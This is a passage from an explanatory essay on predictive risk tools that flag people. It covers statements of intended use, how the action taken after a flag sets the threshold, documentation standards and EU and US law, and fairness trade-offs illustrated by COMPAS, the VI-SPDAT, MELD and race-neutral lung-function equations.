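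They compared racial groups using the equalised odds difference, which is the largest gap between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. The results ranged from 0, meaning no gap, to 1, the largest possible gap. They were only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.19), so choosing the most accurate model would not have reliably given one with small gaps.

| Choice | Share of the variation in the fairness measure |
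|---|---|
| How to divide people between training and test data | 37.5% |
| That division in combination with the threshold | 31.3% |
| The threshold | 8.1% |
| Any other single choice or combination | Less than 1% each |

Leaving out race or sex therefore made little difference by itself, just as removing sensitive variables in Allegheny narrowed the racial gap only slightly. The learning method and the way ages and incomes were grouped also had little effect on their own.

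The division of the data mattered most, which is odd because it should not greatly change what a model learns from a large dataset. This is probably because some of the racial groups were tiny, with the smallest making up 0.01% of the data. If only two people in a group have the outcome, the true positive rate can only be 0, 50% or 100%, and a measure based on the largest gap between groups will pick up these extremes. Simson and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with different random divisions, so the pattern was not a fluke. But it probably reflects the measure's sensitivity to small groups more than changes in who would be flagged.

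Their second experiment supports this reading. They kept every model and its predictions the same and changed only the evaluation, for example by merging all minority groups into one or testing on people from a single city. There were 28 ways to do this. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest results differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 under the original evaluation and a perfect 0 under another. A company could exploit this by publishing only the most flattering result, which the team calls "fairness hacking".

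Later experiments also found that results depend on the details of the test. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found that fairness measures conflicted on the same model and data, and that their results changed with the threshold and the definition of the groups. *FairSelect* (2026) compared many techniques for reducing differences between groups. Most runs that used a single technique did not improve the fairness measures, and some made the differences worse. Some techniques reduced the differences but greatly lowered the AUC, while certain combinations reduced them without lowering it. A developer therefore can't assume that a technique that worked elsewhere will work on a new tool, and has to test it on the people the tool will assess, with the same threshold and form of output that its users will see. In Allegheny, that would mean testing it on whole families.

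## What must a statement of intended use say?

A statement of intended use should record whom the tool will assess and what threshold its users will apply, because developers can't test the tool on those people at that threshold until both are written down. It should also contain whatever later evaluators of the tool will need, including auditors, hospital committees deciding what to buy, and judges hearing complaints from people the tool flagged.

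*Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* (2022) reports interviews with 46 clinicians, administrators and technical staff at one American academic medical centre. The researchers asked about an imaginary model that predicts serious illness from hepatitis C, which doctors can cure, but only with an expensive drug. The staff wanted to know who had built the model and who else used it, what data and methods it was based on, whether anyone had reviewed and updated it, and whether it had worked on patients like theirs. Ten experts on prediction and health equity added the model's purpose to this list. A hospital could use the same predictions to find patients who need the drug or to limit spending on it, and the experts thought these uses had fundamentally different implications.

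A purpose also has to be specific enough to guide the design. Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, consider "detecting objects in images" too vague, because it leaves open which objects, in which images and for what reason. They prefer the example of a supermarket chain that looks for anomalies in its water consumption to find faults and waste less water. Developers who know this can concentrate on anomalies that might come from faults. Enni and Assent want an objective to specify the kind of data, the task, the reason for it and the context of use. For tools that flag people, it also needs to specify what happens after a flag, because that partly determines how bad each error is.

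### How the action changes the threshold

Suppose a tool estimates the chance that an older person will need hospital treatment for a fall in the next year. If the tool flags someone, a physiotherapist visits them at home for an hour, looks for hazards and teaches exercises. Suppose also that such a fall is as bad as 40 unnecessary visits, and that a visit prevents one fall in four. For a person with a risk of p, a visit prevents p/4 falls on average, which is worth 40 × p/4 = 10p visits. The visit is worth making if 10p is more than 1, so the threshold for flagging someone is 10%.

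In general, if an action costs V and prevents a share e of outcomes that each do harm H, the threshold is

t = V / (e × H).

This is the earlier threshold formula with the action stated. Not visiting someone who would fall loses a benefit worth ten visits but saves one visit, so a miss is as bad as nine false positives.

Now suppose that the health district replaces the visits with classes that cost as much but prevent only one fall in eight. The threshold rises to 20%, and people with risks between 10% and 20% should no longer get an offer. The scores are the same, and nobody has changed their mind about how bad falls are. A statement that gives a threshold without the action is therefore incomplete, and its authors have to revise the threshold when the action changes. (The formula assumes that the action works equally well at every level of risk, which the district would need to check.)

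### A vague statement and a full one

A developer might write of the falls tool, "Our tool uses machine learning to identify older patients at risk of falls and to support clinicians in delivering better care." The table shows what a full statement for the same tool could contain.

| Item | Full statement | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| User | Practice nurses in one health district | Whether the nurses understand the scores |
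| People assessed | Patients aged 65 or over living in their own homes, but not in care homes | Whether the scores are calibrated for these patients and for groups among them |
| Moment of use | The annual health review, with records up to that day | Whether all the inputs exist by then |
| Decision | Whether to offer a home visit | Whether nurses also use the scores for other decisions |
| Action after a flag | A one-hour visit within four weeks, which the patient may refuse | Whether the visits take place, and how many falls they prevent |
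| Target and known gaps | Hospital treatment for a fall within 12 months, which leaves out falls treated at home or never reported | Whether some groups are less likely to go to hospital after a fall |
| Threshold and cost ratio | 10%, because a fall is as bad as 40 visits and a visit prevents one fall in four, so a miss is as bad as nine false positives | Whether patients and staff accept the comparison, and whether the evidence supports the one in four |
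| Alternative it replaces | Visiting only people who fell in the past year | Whether the tool has a higher net benefit than this simpler rule |
| Uses ruled out | Decisions about surgery, driving licences, insurance or cuts to home care | Whether anyone has obtained the scores for these purposes |

An assessor who has only the vague statement can calculate an AUC after guessing which outcome "at risk of falls" refers to, but the result may be misleading even if the guess is right. Suppose one input is whether the patient has a walking frame, and staff often record the frame only after a fall. The tool could look very accurate on a complete set of old records but perform badly at a health review, before staff have recorded the frame. To find this problem, the assessor must know when nurses use the tool.

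The vague statement would also cover a hospital that used the scores to refuse hip replacements to people likely to fall. An assessor who found that the tool flagged one ethnic group more often than another could not tell whether this helped or harmed the first group, because a flag might lead to either an offer of help or a refusal of surgery.

A full statement lets critics dispute its claims with evidence and reasons, but it does not make the tool good. Visits may prevent fewer falls than stated, and patients may disagree that a fall is only as bad as 40 visits. If the district chose the threshold to fit its budget, the statement should say so.

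### Guidelines for developers and researchers

Model cards are the best-known format for such statements outside medicine. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers release a one- or two-page document with every trained model. One section covers the main intended uses, the main intended users and out-of-scope uses. The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still has the same three headings. Developers can define the uses as broadly or narrowly as they like, and they are not required to write a card.

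Mitchell and colleagues include a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. They intend the program for entertainment, such as adding cartoon smiles, and for describing photographs to blind people. They rule out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged whether someone appeared to be smiling, not how that person felt. A buyer can learn from this what to avoid and why. They justify the threshold of 0.5 less well. Their only explanation is that four error rates all lie between 0.04 and 0.14 at that threshold, which does not show that the errors are equally harmful.

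Their general instructions are more demanding than their sample. They ask developers why they chose a threshold, and which errors they prioritised and why. They note that people who run a surveillance system may want few misses, while the people under surveillance may want few false positives. But they do not ask developers how many false positives a miss counted as, so a developer could answer "we prioritised a low false negative rate" without revealing whether the number was two or 200. *Building Trust* (2024) points out that the intended-use section covers who should use a model and for what, but not how they should use it. In the falls example, that would include when to use the model and what to do after a flag.

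TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for medical papers that develop or test prediction models. Authors should describe the target population, the intended users and the model's purpose in the course of a patient's care. They should define the outcome and its time horizon, explain why they chose it, and state whether they assessed it consistently across social groups. If the model sorts patients into classes, they should explain how they found the thresholds. These items cover most of the table above, but authors do not have to state how many false positives they consider as bad as a miss. Those who report net benefit at a chosen threshold indirectly give such a number.

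PROBAST+AI, which Moons and colleagues published in 2025, is for people who appraise such studies. Reviewers begin with the use they have in mind, then judge whether the study's participants, predictors and outcome fit it. The same study of hospital patients could therefore be applicable for a reviewer advising a hospital but not for one advising a GP. Reviewers also judge the risk of bias in a study's methods, but PROBAST+AI does not require them to find a stated cost ratio. Both guidelines are voluntary, although journals can require authors to complete the TRIPOD+AI checklist.

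### Intended purpose in European law

The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as given in the instructions, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people for jobs or credit, must plan for this purpose and for misuse they can reasonably foresee. Their instructions must state the purpose, the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

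The Act requires providers to describe in their technical documentation what they designed the system to optimise, and to explain the trade-offs they made. A full explanation would include how they weighted errors, but the Act does not require a cost ratio, and the documentation is for the authorities rather than the public.

An organisation that puts a system to a new purpose can take on its provider's duties. Suppose a council buys a program to forecast how many home visits its area will need, a use that is not high-risk, and then uses the program's scores to decide who qualifies for home care. The Act lists decisions on eligibility for essential public services as high-risk, so the council would have to manage the risks, write the documentation and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider would have to supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly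 ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. An organisation can also take on a provider's duties by changing the assessed purpose of a system that is already high-risk.

These duties are law but do not yet apply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, also gives the December date for systems on the high-risk list, so the council in the example would not have to comply until then.

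### Intended use in American law

The US federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) takes a different approach for medical devices, defining intended use by the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the label. Regulators can infer that intent from the label, advertising, the product's design or how the firm distributes it. A later seller who intends a different use must supply new labelling. But the duty falls on packers, distributors and sellers, so a hospital that finds its own new use for a device does not take on the maker's duties as a European council might.

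The definition does not mention the harm that errors cause. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, does tell its reviewers to consider the harm from false positives and false negatives when they weigh a new diagnostic device's benefits and risks. But reviewers can judge a device carefully without giving its users a ratio of these harms to compare with their own.

Many predictive tools in American hospitals fall outside the FDA's device review. For some of these, a separate federal rule has required more disclosure than the device regulation. Since January 2025, developers of health-record software certified by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) have had to make 31 facts available to users about any predictive tool that comes with the software. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists the tool's intended use,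 patients and users, and its role in decisions, such as whether it informs a clinician's judgement or replaces it. The list also includes situations in which users should not apply the tool, its known risks, and who funded its development, but not a cost ratio.

The ONC has now abolished this requirement. Developers will no longer have to display the information, keep it up to date or carry out the associated risk management, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a November 2026 report to Congress by the GAO, the government's auditors. In a February 2026 letter about the proposed rule, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification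 criteria. The final rule removed only 14, but it still dropped the disclosure requirement for predictive tools.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the ONC justified the removal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules should deal with the safety of algorithms. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is for the whole rule, not for these disclosures alone. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the real readers were the staff who buy and oversee software. That reply is persuasive, because a nurse with a patient in the room does not need to read how a tool's threshold was set, but somebody should have read it before the hospital installed the tool. Hospitals that want the information will now have to ask for it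 in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers about the costs of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Voluntary | Reasons for the threshold and which errors had priority |
| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary guideline | Reasons for thresholds and performance measures |
| PROBAST+AI | Voluntary appraisal tool | No cost ratio |
| EU AI Act | In force, with high-risk duties starting in 2027 and 2028 | What the system optimises and the trade-offs behind it |
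| US device rules | In force | Nothing in the definition, though reviewers may weigh both errors |
| ONC disclosures | In force until 28 December 2026 | Known risks, but not how bad one error is compared with the other |

None of the six requires anyone to publish a cost ratio. Enni and Assent come closest among proposals for developers, because they want the training objective to account for the different kinds of errors and their relative values. But they do not give those values for their example, an image-recognition model, and justify its training objective by the number of correct predictions it should produce. Omitting the values hardly matters for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but for the falls tool it would leave out the judgement that determines who gets a visit.

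### State v. Loomis

COMPAS, the risk score that American courts use, has been used for something other than its stated purpose. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the judge included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The report also carried a warning that such scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the scores among the reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

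Loomis argued that the use of a risk score at his sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because the tool's maker kept the method of weighting the inputs secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had other, independent reasons for it. The court also ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may use them to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to set the conditions of supervision, and to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, provided the score does not settle the matter. Reports that contain the scores must carry written warnings, including that the developers made the tool for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

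These limits are hard to apply. When a judge chooses between prison and probation, a finding that the offender cannot live safely in the community is a reason for prison. If a low score can keep someone out of prison, someone with a high score loses that chance. The court listed these as different uses, but they can be two descriptions of the same decision. A statement that rules out a use must therefore identify the decision and the action that follows, so that nobody can reintroduce the use under another name.

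As with bail, a false positive at sentencing does much more harm than one that leads to unnecessary treatment. A threshold for "high risk" that suits treatment decisions could therefore be far too low for sentencing, whichever side is right in the separate dispute over COMPAS's error rates for Black and White defendants.

### From a first interview to a housing queue

The VI-SPDAT is a short questionnaire for people who are homeless. OrgCode, a consultancy, and Community Solutions, a charity, released it in 2013. Interviewers ask about things like emergency hospital visits, time in jail, health and drug use, and add up points for the answers. The designers called it a pre-screening or triage tool. In the second version, a single adult who scored 8 or more out of 17 was supposed to get a fuller assessment for permanent housing with support services. A score of 4 to 7 led to an assessment for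 shorter-term help, and a score of 0 to 3 meant no housing programme.

The federal housing department required the communities it funds to assess homeless people in a standard way and decide who should have priority. Many adopted the VI-SPDAT questionnaire because it was free and quick, and some ranked people for housing directly by score. The questionnaire was designed to identify who should have a longer interview, but communities were using it to help decide who got a home. The designers were partly responsible, because their score bands allowed communities to end the process for low scorers without a fuller assessment.

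The new use required much more precision. A two-point change in score does little harm if everyone near the cutoff has a second interview, but it can move someone past many others in a queue. Molly Brown and colleagues (2018) found that the questionnaire had poor reliability when people answered it more than once, and that its scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services after being housed.

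Studies also found racial differences. In records from communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington, Wilkey and colleagues (2019) found that people of colour had lower average scores than White people and that White adults more often qualified for permanent supportive housing. Many of the questions were about problems that White respondents were more likely to report. Courtney Cronley found lower scores for Black women than for White women in another set of records. In 2023, the news organisation The Markup reported that Los Angeles gave Black and Latino people lower priority scores than White people.

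Lower average scores do not prove that the questionnaire was wrong. If racism in housing makes Black people homeless who would otherwise have kept their homes, Black homeless people may have fewer illnesses on average than White homeless people. The questionnaire could then measure illness correctly and still be a poor guide to who most needs a home. Alternatively, some people may not trust the interviewer enough to disclose drug use or mental illness, which would make the scores wrong even as a measure of illness. To tell these explanations apart, an assessor would have to know which outcome the score was meant to estimate and what would happen to people who scored low. OrgCode began to withdraw the questionnaire around the beginning of 2021.

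The case also shows that a law about AI can leave out tools whose intended use should be stated. The VI-SPDAT is a list of questions with points that people chose, so it would probably not count as an AI system under the European Act, which excludes programs that only follow rules written by humans. But homeless people needed a statement of its intended use just as much as if a neural network had produced the scores.

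### Statements written to avoid liability

A company's lawyers may want the statement to exclude every use that could lead to a lawsuit. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found disclaimers such as "not intended for production" in 11.6% of the completed sections on limitations. Among the top 100 cards, the figure was about 89%. Leading developers may be more careful about warnings, and some of the warnings are surely correct. But a developer that rules out nearly every practical use while encouraging people to download the model tells them little about when it works. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the honesty of the people who write it.

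The legal definitions offer a partial answer because they cover more than the disclaimer. American regulators can compare a label with the firm's advertising and the product's design, and the EU's definition includes sales material. A company that sold the falls tool as a way to cut spending on home care could not easily rely on a sentence in the manual ruling out that use. But under the eCFR rule, regulators cannot conclude that a firm intends an unapproved use of an approved device solely because it knows doctors use it that way.

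A buyer can refuse a statement that only lists exclusions, such as "Not for clinical decisions", because it makes no claim that a test could disprove. A statement such as "Calibrated for people over 65 living at home, with a threshold of 10% for a one-hour visit" could turn out to be false, so a buyer could hold the developer to it. The risk of being held to a specific claim gives cautious companies a reason to stay vague, and some may not provide full statements voluntarily.

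### Useful tools with unplanned uses

Strict limits might also prevent people from discovering new uses for a tool. Doctors often use drugs and devices off-label, meaning for purposes that regulators have not approved. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2021) notes that this is generally legal in the United States and is sometimes the standard of care. Similarly, nobody writing a statement of intended use can foresee every way a predictive tool could be useful.

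A statement of intended use does not need to ban new uses, and the objection would be decisive only against such a ban. The statement shows where the existing evidence stops, so that whoever proposes a new use knows what they still have to test. How much they should test depends on the decision. A doctor who departs from a drug's label for one patient can watch that patient and change course, whereas a city that adopts a score for its housing queue applies any mistake to thousands of people.

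In 2000, for example, researchers at the Mayo Clinic published a formula to predict survival after a procedure that relieves pressure in the veins around the liver. Other researchers then tested it on wider groups of patients with liver disease and found that it predicted their deaths too. In 2002, the American transplant system began to use a version called MELD to rank people waiting for a liver, instead of relying so heavily on waiting time and doctors' subjective assessments.

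The unplanned use was valuable, but it made one flaw in the formula much more serious. MELD includes creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to assess kidney function. Women tend to have less of it because they have less muscle on average, so a woman could get a lower score than a man who was no more likely to die. Since 2023 the transplant system has used a revised formula, MELD 3.0, which adds 1.33 points for women. A difference that small would seldom change a doctor's advice about the original procedure, but it can determine which patient receives the next liver.

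## Why can the same scores be fair for one use and unfair for another?

A change of use made the flaw in MELD more serious. A new use can also reverse which group has cause to complain, even when a tool's scores have no flaw.

Suppose that the people in the 1,000-person example belong to two groups, A and B, and that the scores are calibrated within each group.

| Risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
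| 40% | 25 people | 75 people |
| 10% | 100 people | 200 people |
| 2% | 350 people | 250 people |
| Total | 475 people | 525 people |
| Expected to have the outcome | 27 people | 55 people |

The users flag everyone with a risk of 40%. In group A they flag 25 people, of whom 10 have the outcome and 15 do not. In group B they flag 75 people, of whom 30 have the outcome and 45 do not.

Suppose first that the outcome is benefit fraud and that a flag leads to an investigation. The users flag 15 of the 448 honest people in group A, or 3.3%, and 45 of the 470 honest people in group B, or 9.6%. An honest person in group B is nearly three times as likely to be investigated as one in group A.

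Now suppose that the scores and the threshold stay the same, but the outcome is a serious fall and people who are flagged get a visit from a physiotherapist. The users don't flag 17 of the 27 people in group A who will fall (63%), or 25 of the 55 in group B (45%). This time group A is worse off, because its members are more likely to go without help they need.

Some flags bring both a burden and a benefit. In Allegheny County, an investigation can protect the child but be an ordeal for the parents. With these numbers, parents in group B and children in group A would each have a reason to object.

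### What the main fairness measures compare

A fairness measure is a statistic that compares a tool's results between groups. The table gives four common ones for the example.

| Fairness measure | Group A | Group B | When it is most relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people flagged | 5.3% | 14.3% | Groups should receive similar shares of something, such as jobs |
| Share of flagged people who have the outcome | 40% | 40% | Users need a flag to mean the same thing in every group |
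| False positive rate | 3.3% | 9.6% | A flag brings a burden |
| Share of people with the outcome who are missed | 63% | 45% | A flag brings help |

Statistical parity means flagging an equal share of each group. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it suitable for employment or university admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting crime. In the example, flagging 10% of each group would mean flagging about 22 people in group A with a 10% risk and leaving out about 22 people in group B with a 40% risk. If a flag brings help, this choice makes sense only if the recorded outcome is a poor guide to need, as it was for the health tool that predicted costs.

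A tool has predictive parity if flagged people are equally likely to have the outcome in each group. Calibrated scores do not guarantee this. If the users in the example lower the threshold to 10%, they will flag 125 people in group A, of whom 20 have the outcome, and 275 in group B, of whom 50 have it. Flagged people then have a 16% risk in group A and an 18% risk in group B, because the mix of scores above the threshold differs between the groups.

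### Why a tool cannot satisfy every measure

A better tool usually could not make all these measures equal, because the groups have different base rates. The outcome occurs in 5.7% of people in group A and 10.5% of people in group B.

Chouldechova shows the conflict with a formula. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who have the outcome, FNR the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses, and FPR the false positive rate. In a group of n people, np have the outcome, and the tool flags np × (1 − FNR) of them. For each of these true positives, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the n(1 − p) people without the outcome gives

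FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A, the false positive rate is 27/448 × 1.5 × 10/27, or 3.3%. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor, which depends on the base rate, differs. Their false positive rates must therefore differ too, unless the tool raises no false positives in either group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result that does not depend on a threshold. They consider three conditions:

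1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People without the outcome have the same average score, x, in both groups.
3. People with the outcome have the same average score, y, in both groups.

If the scores are calibrated, a group's scores add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. In group A, for example, 25 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.1 + 350 × 0.02 = 27. The group's average score therefore equals its base rate, which means that

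(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If the two groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy this equation for both only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tool must predict every case perfectly. Otherwise, the three conditions are compatible only when the base rates are equal. Even then, a tool may not satisfy them. Giving everyone the average score would satisfy them, but it would give users no information.

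Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their proof also applies to estimates people make without a computer.

Users can still equalise one measure if they accept a difference in another. In the example, they could also flag half of the people in group A who have a 10% risk. The share missed in group A would fall from 63% to 44%, about the same as in group B. But the false positive rate in group A would rise to 13%, and only 20% of its flagged members would have the outcome, compared with 40% in group B. Users would also be flagging some people in group A but not people in group B with the same risk. These differences may be worth accepting if flagged people receive help, but if they are investigated, the differences would be difficult to justify to the additional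 45 innocent people flagged in group A.

### The COMPAS dispute

Interest in these results grew out of an argument about COMPAS, the risk score in *State v. Loomis*. In its May 2016 investigation *Machine Bias*, the American news organisation ProPublica accused the program of bias against Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the program was unbiased.

ProPublica's journalists obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which mainly used them to decide whether to release people before trial. They then checked who was arrested again within two years, as *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica counted every score above 4 as a flag.

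| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| Not flagged, among those arrested again | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows, which show that the errors mostly went against Black defendants and in favour of White ones. Northpointe emphasised the last row, because a judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely the defendant is to be arrested again. According to ProPublica, the company called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores.

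Chouldechova's formula largely supports Northpointe on the arithmetic. If COMPAS had missed the same share of Black and White people who were arrested again, and a flag had been equally reliable for both groups, the difference in base rates would still have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. Chouldechova also found large differences in error rates when only scores above 7 counted as flags, which is the threshold some critics thought ProPublica should have used.

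ProPublica's dataset also mistakenly included too many people who had been arrested again, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1% (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). Correcting this barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the central finding still held.

The two sides were therefore mostly disagreeing about which comparison mattered. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencing judge's point of view and biased from a defendant's. Chouldechova makes the defendant's side precise by imagining a court that gives a longer penalty to everyone with a flag. If a flag adds 30 days in jail, then among people who would not be arrested again, Black defendants would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than White defendants, which is 30 days multiplied by the difference in false positive rates.

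The comparison changes if the people flagged get help. Chouldechova mentions a risk score that federal probation officers use to decide who needs support to avoid reoffending. If Broward County had used COMPAS to offer drug treatment, the main complaint would have come from White defendants, because 48% of the White defendants who were arrested again would not have been offered it. This use is realistic, since many risk tools began as a way to tell judges what treatment a person might need, and one Californian judge told ProPublica that the scores helped to avoid wasting scarce places in treatment programmes.

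Tim Brennan, who helped create COMPAS, testified in Paul Zilly's appeal that he had not designed it for sentencing. Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail, but the judge saw Zilly's high score for risk of violent crime and imposed two years in state prison. After Brennan testified, the judge cut the sentence by six months, to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that sentence without COMPAS.

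For decisions about detention, ProPublica chose the more relevant measure of who is harmed by mistakes. But a higher false positive rate for Black defendants does not show that COMPAS treated a Black defendant worse than a White defendant with the same risk. In the two-group example, the false positive rates differ even though everyone with a 40% risk is flagged and nobody else is. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, similarly argue that both fair and unfair decisions can produce unequal results, so anyone who finds a gap still has to find its cause.

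Northpointe's measure has a different weakness, because it treats re-arrest as equivalent to reoffending, when re-arrest is a poor proxy. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a higher score, after accounting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. COMPAS has no question about race, so the gap must come from its other questions, one of which is whether a parent ever went to jail or prison. Brennan said that leaving out items linked to race, such as poverty and unemployment, would make the score less accurate. That may be true, but it does not settle whether a court should hold a parent's imprisonment against a defendant.

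Fairness measures also cannot show whether a use is legitimate. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial difference. Someone who thinks the state should never jail people for crimes they have not committed would still object. Narayanan regards fairness measures as signs that a whole system may be discriminatory, rather than as targets for a tool to meet. An equity assessment, the overall judgement of whether a tool as used treats groups justly, must therefore include more than these measures.

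### When everyone wants the same result

Defendants all want a low risk score, whatever their true risk. A patient choosing whether to take a statin has no such preference. If the score is too low, the patient may miss a useful drug, and if it is too high, the patient may take tablets they don't need. Paulus and Kent call decisions like the defendant's polar and decisions like the patient's non-polar.

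In medicine, some polar decisions distribute something patients want, such as a donor organ or an intensive care bed, and others impose something they want to avoid, such as quarantine or commitment to a psychiatric hospital. In both cases, the interests of the people assessed conflict with one another or with the decision-maker's, so Paulus and Kent think fairness measures are relevant. For non-polar decisions, they think it is enough for the predictions to be accurate for every group.

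Including race as an input to a predictive model can benefit minority patients. Suppose that 1,000 patients have identical records apart from race. Of these, 900 belong to a group with a 6% risk of heart disease and 100 to a group with a 12% risk. A model that ignores race will give everyone the average, 6.6%. If doctors offer statins to patients with a predicted risk of at least 10%, they won't offer them to the smaller group, even though its actual risk is above that threshold. A model that includes race will give the smaller group a score of 12%, so doctors will offer its members statins.

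Now suppose the same numbers are risks of failing to repay a loan, and a bank refuses anyone above 10%. Including race would lead the bank to refuse all 100 people in the smaller group, of whom 88 would have repaid. The predictions would be more accurate, but the bank would benefit at the expense of reliable applicants. Paulus and Kent consider this unethical even if it makes lending more efficient.

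The argument for including race in non-polar decisions has some support from practice. Researchers developed the Framingham score for heart disease in a Massachusetts town whose population was nearly all White, and it predicted poorly for some minorities. A later American calculator used separate equations for White and African American patients. But the argument holds only if race adds information that the model lacks. If race predicts illness because it is linked to pollution or poverty, developers might do better to measure those directly.

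A decision can also be partly polar. If a health service cannot afford statins for everyone, for example, patients need a high score to get them. NICE avoids much of this problem by allowing statins for people below its threshold who want them.

Paulus and Kent acknowledge that the same prediction may serve both kinds of decision. Doctors use equations that estimate kidney function both to choose safe drug doses, which is a non-polar decision, and to decide who can join the transplant waiting list, which is a polar one. These equations used to include race. The American transplant system later required a race-neutral equation and told hospitals to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost because of the old one.

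### Race adjustment in lung-function tests

Lung-function tests have an even wider range of uses. In spirometry, a person blows into a device that measures how much air they can force out, and how quickly. Doctors compare the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades, many also took account of race, using equations that predicted lower values for Black people, so the same result looked healthier in a Black patient than in a White patient.

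In 2022, the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, replaced its 2012 equation for predicting lung function with one that does not use race. Suppose a Black veteran breathes out 2.7 litres in the first second of a breathing test. This is 75% of the 3.6 litres predicted by the old equation, but 69% of the 3.9 litres predicted by the new one. Under the rules for American veterans, 75% counts as a 10% disability and 69% as a 30% disability, so the new equation would increase the veteran's payments. But the standard for firefighters disqualifies anyone below 70%, so the new equation would also prevent the veteran from getting a job in the fire service.

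Madhusoodanan's *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* describes a 2024 study by James Diao and colleagues. They used data on about 369,000 people to project what would happen across the United States if everyone switched to the new equation.

| Use | What a worse result brings | Effect on Black people | Effect on White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing low lung volume without blocked airways | More tests and possibly treatment | 2.34 million more with this finding | 5.37 million fewer with this finding |
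| Eligibility for firefighting | Disqualification | 754,000 more disqualified | 1.27 million fewer disqualified |
| Disability payments to veterans | Higher payments | $1.10 billion more a year | $0.52 billion less a year |
| Place on the 2020 lung transplant list | Higher priority | 21 places forward on average (with Asian patients) | 4 places back on average (with Hispanic patients) |

Black people would gain payments and priority for transplants but lose access to some jobs, and White people would see the opposite effects. The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for those jobs. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the study's estimates and expects a smaller effect.

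Diao and colleagues tested how well each equation predicted symptoms, hospital stays and deaths, and the AUCs differed by about 0.01 at most, so accuracy offers little help in choosing between them. At the usual threshold for an abnormal result, the new equation found more true cases among Black people but also produced more false positives. It did the opposite for White and Hispanic people. Removing race had much the same effect as moving the threshold in different directions for different groups. Whether that is an improvement depends on what follows an abnormal result. For example, surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend lung-cancer surgery to Black patients. Forgoing surgery could spare a patient dangerous complications or deny them a cure.

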